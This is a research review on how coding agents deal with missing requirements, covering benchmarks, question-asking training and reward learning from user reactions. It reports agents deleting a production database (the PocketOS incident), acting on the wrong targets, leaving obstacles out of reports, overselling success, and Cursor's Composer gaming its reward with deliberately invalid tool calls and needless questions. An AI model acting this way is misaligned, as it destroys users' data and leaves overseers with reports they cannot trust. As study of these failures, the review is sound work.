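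Most of these tests involve a few missing facts and a short exchange. In practice, a developer often starts with a rough idea, looks at what the agent has built, and adds to the request. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this with 75 tasks from existing benchmarks. A simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each message, and adds requirements one at a time. It imitates the manner of the most common type of user in real sessions, a terse expert who criticises details. Success on each task depends on the same tests whether the agent gets the requirements gradually or all at once.

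| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed gradually | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 2.1 times |

Success roughly halved for the two strongest models, and the user's manner explains little of the drop. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with a neutral simulated user who supplied the requirements when asked. With the stricter user, they solved three to five fewer of the 75 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

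These agents mostly learned what the user wanted. By the end, the work of Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 addressed more than 90% of the user's goals on average, according to a model that scored each version. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts across all the models. About a third of the labels were technical mistakes, and another third were requirements that the agent had been told about but never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions accounted for 14%. In a further 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, which is a fault in the benchmark. An agent therefore has to learn each requirement from the stakeholder and also keep meeting it as everything around it changes.

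Mistakes that nobody notices make later work harder too. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. At that rate, about 36% of chains would contain no mistakes (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and 39% actually contained none. In another 12%, later work repaired the damage by the end. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

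These requests were fully specified, so the agents' errors were coding errors, not misreadings of unclear instructions. A wrong assumption about what the owner wants would probably spread in the same way, because later code will depend on it and nothing marks it as a guess. When agents in the experiment received an outside message that their work had failed verification, and had one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

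### Pushback in real sessions

A correction from the user serves the same purpose as that outside message, but it takes up the user's time. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted corrections as well as successes in *SWE-Together*. They rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions and had a simulated user step in with something the original user had said when the agent's work called for it. An explicit correction counted as 1 and a gentler hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of its runs and needed 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, higher success rates were associated with fewer corrections.

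That relationship doesn't show that the stronger models understand users better, because a model that writes fewer bugs will also need less correcting. When people compared sessions from Wu and colleagues' simulated user with the originals, they mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. But the researchers kept only about 1% of the recorded sessions, partly to ensure clear goals, so the tasks under-represent users who were unsure what they wanted.

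SWE-chat is the main record of real behaviour, and several of these benchmarks draw on it. By September 2026, it held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 code repositories. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% when interruptions are included.

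About 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits, the saved versions of a project. The largest part of the rest, about 30%, was code that users left out. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, the survival rate was slightly higher, at 65.0%, perhaps because the agents' work was better or because users checked it less.

The gap between the 3% and the 46% does not show that agents should ask fifteen times as often. Pushback includes reports of ordinary bugs, which no question would have prevented, and complaints about things users had not thought of until they saw the result. Some discarded code was probably an experiment that served its purpose. A language model also judged 87.5% of the sessions to be at least half successful, so most of these problems occurred on the way to a usable result. The participants were early adopters who had agreed to publish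 their sessions, and other users may complain less or give up sooner.

Users may tolerate this arrangement because turns are usually short. Baumann and colleagues also report that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds. If an agent guesses wrong in a turn that short, the user loses about as much time as a question would have taken. The longest turns run for nearly an hour, and a wrong guess at the start of one wastes far more time.

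### Wrong guesses on live systems

Some guesses cannot be undone. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, an agent was reportedly working in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built around operations like this one. It has 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions differ only in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

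The agents acted on the wrong target or went beyond the intended scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and the program around it. Among runs in which an agent did anything, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. How precisely the instruction described the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were safe and correct, compared with 9% for the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one".

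That last figure is low almost by design, because several objects fit the description and an agent that picks one will usually be wrong. The rate at which agents acted is more informative. They still acted in about 60% of those runs, compared with 71% when the target was clear, even though they had enough information to see that there were several candidates.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that sensibly weighs guessing against asking should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. The small difference may also be because the wording that signalled higher stakes was too subtle.

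The program running the model had a large effect on whether it asked the user a question when it hesitated. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex program, but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in way to question the user makes the difference. If they are right, adding one would be an easy improvement, but they did not test the explanation separately.

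All five configurations used models that were small or inexpensive for their time, and the agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off. These prompts would stop some of the mistakes, but fewer than one might hope. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those approvals are surely correct, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may not notice that the next one names the wrong database.

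### Telling the user what happened

An agent that doesn't ask can still report what it assumed and what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the cause was the models' default behavior rather than an inability to report obstacles.

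Instructions cannot make an agent report a mistake it doesn't know about. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When the researchers asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. An agent that misses its own mistake would honestly report that the work was complete. Exaggeration that looks deliberate seems much less common. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

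An agent can also list only the assumptions it has identified, such as the 30 seconds it chose for the customer's wait. If it never considered that large orders might need a person's approval, it won't list its assumption that they don't.

### Questions as a burden

A coding agent's questions interrupt people and hold up the work until they reply, and many are pointless. Fang and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that asks a question whenever several programs written from the same instruction behave differently. With GPT-5-mini, only 14% of its questions were about information that was actually missing, partly because programs also differ when one of them has a bug. A developer who got six needless questions for every useful one would soon turn the feature off.

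An agent can avoid most of this by picking the most likely reading, stating it, and continuing to work. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the owner's time, mostly because of the interruption, while reading a stated assumption takes one minute and correcting a wrong one takes 15. If the agent guesses right with probability p, stating the assumption takes 1 + 15(1 − p) minutes of the owner's time on average, which is less than five minutes when p is above about 73%. If a correction would take three hours, p has to be above about 98%.

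The numbers are invented, but they show why the objection is right for much everyday work and wrong for live systems. A 30-second limit in a draft module can be fixed by changing one line, but in a running shop it may lose customers before anybody reads the agent's note. The calculation also depends on the owner reading that note. The owner can easily miss an assumption in the fortieth line of a summary, and later requests will then build on it. Assumptions are therefore safer when turns and reports are short, and long autonomous runs strengthen the case for asking at the start.

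The benchmarks provide little evidence about when real users would want an agent to ask rather than go ahead. Some penalise extra questions, but their simulated users always reply and never lose patience. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real person.

Agents could also avoid asking the same thing twice. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* introduces a benchmark of 600 coding sessions in which each user's requests are ambiguous in recurring ways. An assistant can check how that user's earlier sessions ended. If a user meant "unpaid at the nightly reconciliation" by "failed" last month, they probably mean the same this month. Remembering past sessions would help owners with unusual needs, but the agent would have to detect when their practice changes.

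Asking a question or stating an assumption would not be enough to fix the original retry module, because its owner shares the mistaken assumption. The agent's message would have to include what the logs show.

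## Training agents to ask for missing requirements

Ordinary RLVR cannot teach an agent to ask about the checkout owner's ten-second limit, because nobody is there to answer and asking earns no reward. Developers can fix both problems by starting with a complete specification, moving some requirements from the instruction to a simulated user, and keeping the tests that depend on those requirements. In the checkout example, they would leave retries in the instruction, give the limit to the simulated owner, and use a hidden test to reject any module that kept a customer waiting for 11 seconds.

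Because the developers know what they removed, a program can check whether the agent recovered it. They can reward a question that asks for something they removed, or reward finished work that passes the hidden tests. Tong and colleagues rewarded questions about missing premises in maths problems, but nobody answered the questions. In the software versions of this method, the simulated user answers and the agent continues working.

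### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), built by the data and evaluation company Scale AI, is one of the most carefully controlled sets of tasks with missing requirements. It adapts 300 tasks from existing benchmarks. Half are software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half ask for a database query in SQL. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% are missing facts, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

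The annotators rejected any missing requirement that an agent could guess or find by searching the project. They ruled out common defaults, such as three retries, but allowed a precise timeout in milliseconds. A task qualified only if models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the missing requirements.

The agent asks questions through a tool, where a Llama model compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns a prepared answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and the business notes, but 11% when it had only the instruction and the question tool.

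The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 ≈ 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

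The table gives results for the four models in the paper. A model succeeds at a task if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
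| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgement about when to ask, since they can do the work once they have the information. That seems right, but the models miss individual gaps less often than the fall in success suggests, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail the task. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would resolve all four at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual success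 rate of 39.3%.

The two strongest models have lower recall on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with common patterns without noticing that they are guessing. In one database task, GPT-5.4 also wrote a query that used a column called `economic_resilience`, even though the business notes stated that the column did not exist. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

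Newer models do much better. In December 2026, the top models on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page are Muse Wonder 1.0 with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be the percentage of tasks passed. Opus 4.6 has 38.33 on the leaderboard, but its two success rates in the paper average about 24%, so the two sources are not directly comparable. On the leaderboard alone, the best score is more than twice that of Opus 4.6. The improvement could come from training on similar tasks, better general ability, or exposure to the 200 tasks that Scale AI has made public.

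### A reward for each useful question

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an openly released model, to ask better questions. Each question earned 0.3 if it hit a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated a gap already resolved. At the end, the model earned a further reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had found. An agent that asked four questions and found all four of a task's gaps would earn 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2. An agent that asked no questions would earn 0. The agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five gaps would earn 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6.

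These numbers determine how much interruption the training encourages. In a task with four gaps, a hit is worth 0.3 plus another 0.25 of coverage, and a miss costs 0.1. A question with probability q of hitting a new gap therefore pays when

0.55q > 0.1(1 − q), or q > 15%

At that threshold, the agent would ask five or six useless questions for each useful one. A busy owner would probably want a larger penalty.

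Trinh and colleagues trained separate versions on database and software tasks, with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out tasks in each domain. The copy of *HiL Bench* on Scale AI's website charts the results.

| Held-out tasks | Measure | Before training | After training on the other domain | After training on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Ask-F1 | 18% | about 30% | 46% |
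| Database queries | Success | 11% | not labelled | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | about 12% | 21% |
| Software | Success | 1% | not labelled | 7% |

The model was not rewarded for completing tasks, so the higher success rates suggest that it used at least some of the answers it got. But with 30 held-out tasks, the increases amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks. The improvement in Ask-F1 is larger, and training on the other domain produced a little under half of it.

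Trinh and colleagues conclude from this transfer that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty". But every task in both domains has at least three gaps and the same question tool, so the model may simply have learned that requests in this setting always lack something and that it should keep asking. Precision rose along with recall, so the questions were also better targeted. Still, none of the tasks was complete, so the results do not show whether the trained model would avoid asking questions when a request is clear.

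Instructions can also change how much agents ask, without any training. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on 3%, partly because some of these products discourage questions once the agent has started to implement. When the researchers added a question tool, guidance on when and how to ask, and strongly worded reminders, Codex's success rate rose to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only to 15%.

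Codex asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5, when warned that it would fail the task if it did not ask. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from a tendency not to ask or from the product's settings. Claude Code responded more to a rule against treating patterns in the codebase as answers.

That rule works on HiL-Bench because the annotators made sure the project never contains the answer. Real projects often do contain it, and an agent with Claude Code's extra rule would still ask the owner. Training only on HiL-Bench tasks could teach the same habit, since agents are rewarded for asking and never for looking something up.

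### Questions that users can answer

A question can address a real gap in the requirements and still fail because the user does not know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to account for this. CLARITI writes all its questions before work starts, a simulated user answers them using the complete issue, and a separate coding agent then writes the code.

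They first measured which kinds of information affect a coding agent's success. They had GPT-5 rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified to leave out details such as error messages or steps to reproduce the bug. Across 700 rewritten issues, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then fitted statistical models that predicted success from the kinds of information each issue still contained.

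The relevance reward uses the results as weights. A question about the error itself has a weight of 0.34, and one about an outside source, such as linked documentation, has 0.065. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order of the weights is only approximate.

The answerability reward is the share of questions whose answers appear in the complete issue. Someone reporting a bug can usually paste an error message, but probably can't explain the order in which the software's internal components run. Another reward penalises questions that the shortened issue already answers, because a model could otherwise earn the full answerability reward by asking about things the user had just said. A third penalises questions so generic that they would fit any issue. All four rewards count equally, but a set of questions that does badly on an early one gets nothing for the later ones.

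One issue is about unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program. The table compares the models on 250 issues.

| Source of the questions | Success | Questions per issue | Answerable |
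|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Complete issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by three issues, so they are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the success lost when information was hidden. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may ask better questions without special training.

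Only about one of CLARITI's three questions per issue had an answer, compared with about two of GPT-5's five. CLARITI apparently did as well with fewer answers because it asked about more useful things. About 26% of its questions concerned the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

Success fell to 32.0% when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the relevance reward, and to 24.4% when they left out the answerability reward. They attribute the larger drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. But without the answerability reward, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, and its questions raised success to 29.6%. Leaving out the reward must have changed something else about the questions, but these measurements do not identify what.

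CLARITI's training never rewarded a solved issue, because running the coding agent for every set of questions would have cost too much. The method therefore depends on the relevance weights being a good substitute for whether the issue gets solved, and a developer would have to re-estimate them for a different kind of work.

### Rewards for the whole conversation

Rewarding the finished work avoids having to decide in advance what makes a good question. But one score at the end of a long conversation does not show which question helped.

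*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a second model, a critic, that scores each of the agent's turns during training. The agent gets a vague description of a short Python function and has up to ten exchanges with a simulated user who can see the reference code. It succeeds only if its function passes all ten hidden tests. The critic also sees the reference code, and learns to score turns by comparing more and less successful conversations about the same task. The trainer then samples 16 replies at each turn and trains the agent to prefer those the critic ranks in the top half. For example, if the reference code stopped retrying after ten seconds, the critic could give a high score to a question about time limits before the agent had written any code.

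This training raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.4% to 40.4%, level with GPT-4o. The model reached only 31.2% when the critic had no access to the reference code. The agent is never given that code, so it can still apply its training when no reference exists.

Zhou and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model strong in maths and code, succeeded on 30.3% of these tasks, while GPT-4o succeeded on 40.4%. They take this to mean that o1-mini's gains in maths and code did not carry over to collaboration. But o1-mini was also slightly behind when neither model could ask questions (13.1% against 16.2%), and the two models differ in far more than their reasoning training.

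*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines task success, a penalty for length and a judge's rating of engagement. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The CollabLLM model asked about the details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's reply because it looked complete, but the question scored higher in the simulated conversations because it led to correct code.

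Wu and colleagues also tested the method on 201 crowdworkers, who each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the third assistant, which was only instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it repeated the same ones. Because the participants started with only a rough idea and judged the results themselves, the study is better evidence about real stakeholders than any score from a simulated user. The task was still very different from a software project, where a mistaken requirement may go unnoticed for months.

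Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on questions about a passage of text, where some requests were clear. They had trained this version of the model only on coding conversations.

| | Untrained model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for clarification when the question is ambiguous | 16% | 53% |
| Asks for clarification when the question is clear | 10% | 28% |

The habit of asking carried over from coding, as did some ability to tell when a question was needed, since the difference between the two rows grew from about 7 points to 25. But the model now also asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the questions that didn't need it. HiL-Bench's training results could hide a similar increase in unnecessary requests.

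### Simulated users with fixed answers

All these methods hide information that somebody once wrote down, so the gaps differ from those people leave naturally. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly chose which kinds of information to hide. HiL-Bench excludes anything an experienced developer would assume, but stakeholders often leave those things out.

HiL-Bench also requires each hidden item to have one right answer, which keeps the grading fair but excludes preferences that are vague or still forming. When two requirements conflict, the prepared answer resolves the conflict, whereas in a company the two requirements may come from managers who disagree. The list of hidden items is also fixed, so an agent that asks a sensible question the annotators did not think of is told that the question is irrelevant and loses 0.1. Training could therefore discourage some of the questions a real owner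 would most value.

The simulated users also give reliable answers. Zhou and colleagues concede that a real collaborator "might only have a general idea of the desired final product", but they give their simulated user the finished code so that its answers are consistent. An agent trained with such a user has no reason to doubt a reply, so it might accept the checkout owner's mistaken belief about timeouts without checking the logs.

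Some benchmarks simulate more difficult users. Li and colleagues' scripted user for ClarEval may give part of an answer or introduce a new ambiguity, although its replies still come from fixed intentions. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests models with three simulated personalities and examines when each model stops asking. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives agents 100 projects with incomplete client requirements, then scores their answers to questions about those requirements separately from the software they build. The separate scores should help distinguish an agent that never learned a requirement from one that learned it but failed to implement it. But the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client and judges the results, so any unrealistic assumptions about clients could affect both.

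Developers could build more of this variety into training. Some requests would lack nothing, and some would have their missing requirement in the project's files. In others, the simulated owner would be sincerely wrong and the agent could discover the mistake in the logs, as in TiGanEval. Rewarding the agent for passing hidden tests, with a small penalty for each question, would suit this mixture better than rewarding it for asking questions. The agent could then earn the full reward by finding the answer in the logs instead of asking, and would lose the reward if it relied on the owner's mistaken claim. The training would still leave out preferences that owners form only when they see the work.

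## Learning from people's reactions to the work

Training can also reward a model for how real people respond to its work. These rewards can reflect requirements nobody wrote down, including some that people form only when they see the result. For example, the checkout owner objected to the words "payment pending" only on seeing them.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on its customers' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing it, so they use real users instead. Each cycle has six steps:

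1. Cursor deploys a version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. Its software records how users respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks to check that nothing has become much worse.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

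The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because training works best on data from the version being trained. Data from an older version makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Suppose the checkout's owner gets a module that retries for 30 seconds and rewrites it to stop after ten seconds. If the reward depends on whether the agent's code survives, the rewrite lowers it, even though nobody mentioned a limit. But a deleted line doesn't show whether the owner disliked the limit, disliked the style or dropped the whole idea. Over many users, the updates favour whatever people most often keep, so an owner with unusual needs may be served less well, as with hidden tests. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which could help.

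Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If these are relative changes, users sent about 97 dissatisfied messages for every 100 they would have sent before. The gains are small, and a better understanding of what users meant is only one possible cause. Fewer bugs would have the same effect, and so might the 10.3% drop in response time, since shorter waits may make people less irritable.

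Other developers have found reactions hard to use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat model, trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would draw a given reaction, such as an emoji or a request to regenerate it. The paper calls the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

### Questions that avoid a penalty

Cursor's model Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lead to a bad reward. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures.

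In the second case, the model learned to ask too many clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a question, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Suppose an edit that survives earns 1, an edit the user removes earns −1, and a question earns 0. A model with a 30% chance of success expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from editing, so it does better to ask. If its chances are still below 50% after the answer, it does better to ask again. In ordinary RLVR, by contrast, models ask too little because failed guesses aren't penalized.

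Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the pattern and changed the reward. They want Composer to ask about ambiguous prompts, but this reward made its questions depend on its risk of failure. The model would ask about a clear request for a difficult change, but might not ask about a vague request for an easy one. Asking more questions is therefore poor evidence that a model understands people better. The evidence would be more convincing if the questions were mostly about unclear requests and the later code used the answers.

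Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because they are trying to get work done and will complain. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a model must improve as its reward rises. In both of these cases the reward did not capture what users wanted, and Cursor's engineers had to find and fix the fault.

### Rubrics and written feedback

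Other methods give the reward more detail about what was good or bad. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write each rubric using a reference answer. The rubric gives each criterion a weight and labels it as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. A judge model then checks the trained model's answers against the rubric. Compared with training on a judge's single overall rating, the best version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

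A rubric can include needs the user left out, if whoever wrote the reference answer knew about them. For the retry module, "charges each order once" might have a weight of 5, "limits the number of attempts" 3 and "has clear comments" 1. If the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, a module that charges customers twice but meets the other two criteria scores 4/9, or 44%. The stakeholder would give it zero, so some criteria need to act as blockers, as in FrontierCode.

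But a reference answer based on the owner's false belief about timeouts would produce a rubric with the same mistake. Letting the model write its own rubric adds another risk, because a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria could choose a few trivial ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns of this and therefore also scores the answer against an independent rubric.

Rubrics can be useful even where a checker exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

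Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (*RLBFF*; Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from comments people have written about model responses. The method extracts yes-or-no principles from each comment, such as whether the code is readable, and trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. Like raters in RLHF, the commenters can object to things the prompt didn't cover.

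The resulting reward model scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well graders judge responses. Wang and colleagues also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, which matched or beat two reasoning models of the time, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on three general benchmarks at less than 5% of the running cost. Users can choose which principles the reward model applies, so the checkout's owner could ask for reassuring wording, but only after realising that the wording matters.

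### Graders that compare answers with a reference

Some learned graders only compare responses with a reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter grader to do this and give each response a reward between 0 and 1. A model of the same size trained with this grader beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, by 8.6%. The grader can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, which a simple matching program often can't. But it adds no requirements to those in the reference answer, so it accounts for an unstated need only if the reference answer meets that need.

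Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, train without a judge. A language model first picks keywords from up to three reference answers and writes short programs to check features such as length and formatting. Ordinary code then scores each response by whether it contains the keywords in the right order and passes those checks. The table shows scores averaged over five benchmarks of open-ended requests. The models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that started from the base model, which had only been pretrained.

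| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a rubric judge | 37.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 37.3 |
| Imitation of ten times as many examples | 38.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with keyword and format checks | 39.8 |

These checks can reward a model for covering points the user did not ask about. Bad advice can also pass them easily, because "never charge the customer twice" and "charge the customer twice" share most of their keywords.

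### How Kimi K2 kept its grader accurate

A grader of open-ended answers can become unreliable as the model it grades learns which answers score well. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one attempt to prevent this. For prompts without a checkable answer, Kimi K2 wrote several responses, then acted as the critic and compared them in pairs using rubrics. Throughout training, the developers updated the critic using Kimi K2's attempts at tasks that a program could check. If the critic favoured a confident but wrong solution to a maths problem, the program's result could correct the critic.

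The report says this grounds the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data, and lists understanding of user intent among the abilities that improved. It does not compare critics trained with and without the extra data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Practice at finding errors should help a critic notice a faulty argument in an essay. Such practice is much less likely to help with matters of taste, because maths problems contain no information about whether shoppers find "payment pending" alarming.

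Kimi K2's rubrics may also have discouraged the model from admitting doubt, because they favour direct, decisive answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". Kimi K2's technical report acknowledges that the model may overstate its certainty when a request is ambiguous. An agent trained this way might choose a 30-second limit without saying that it had guessed. Later Kimi models may have different rubrics.

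### Preferences that form on seeing a draft

Clarifying questions do little to help people who don't yet know what they want. In an example from *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone. One draft feels too emotional and the next too distant. The user realises only after reading both that the essay should be revealing but restrained. Prototypes help people commissioning software discover what they want in the same way.

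DiscoverLLM trains models with a simulated user whose preferences form a tree, from vague to specific. A user who wants a poem about an animal may discover that they want a pet, and then that they want a cat. They cannot ask for a cat until they have discovered that preference. A draft about a cat can reveal it, and so can a question that mentions cats, but "What type of pet?" gets a vague reply. Near misses also help, because seeing several wrong options narrows the choice. The reward for each reply is

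R = (number of preferences newly discovered) − (length penalty, at most 1)

Kim, Lee and colleagues built the trees by making the features of finished stories, articles and drawings steadily more abstract. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on creative writing after five turns. The discovery score excludes preferences that every model or no model uncovered.

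| Version of Qwen3-8B | Preferences discovered | Preferences met in the final piece | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2% | 30.4% | 3,410 |
| Untrained, told to help users discover what they want | 39.0% | 30.8% | 3,010 |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 34.9% | 31.0% | 1,590 |
| Also trained on better and worse replies | 44.0% | 33.4% | 2,870 |
| Also trained by reinforcement learning on the reward | 45.2% | 33.7% | 2,050 |

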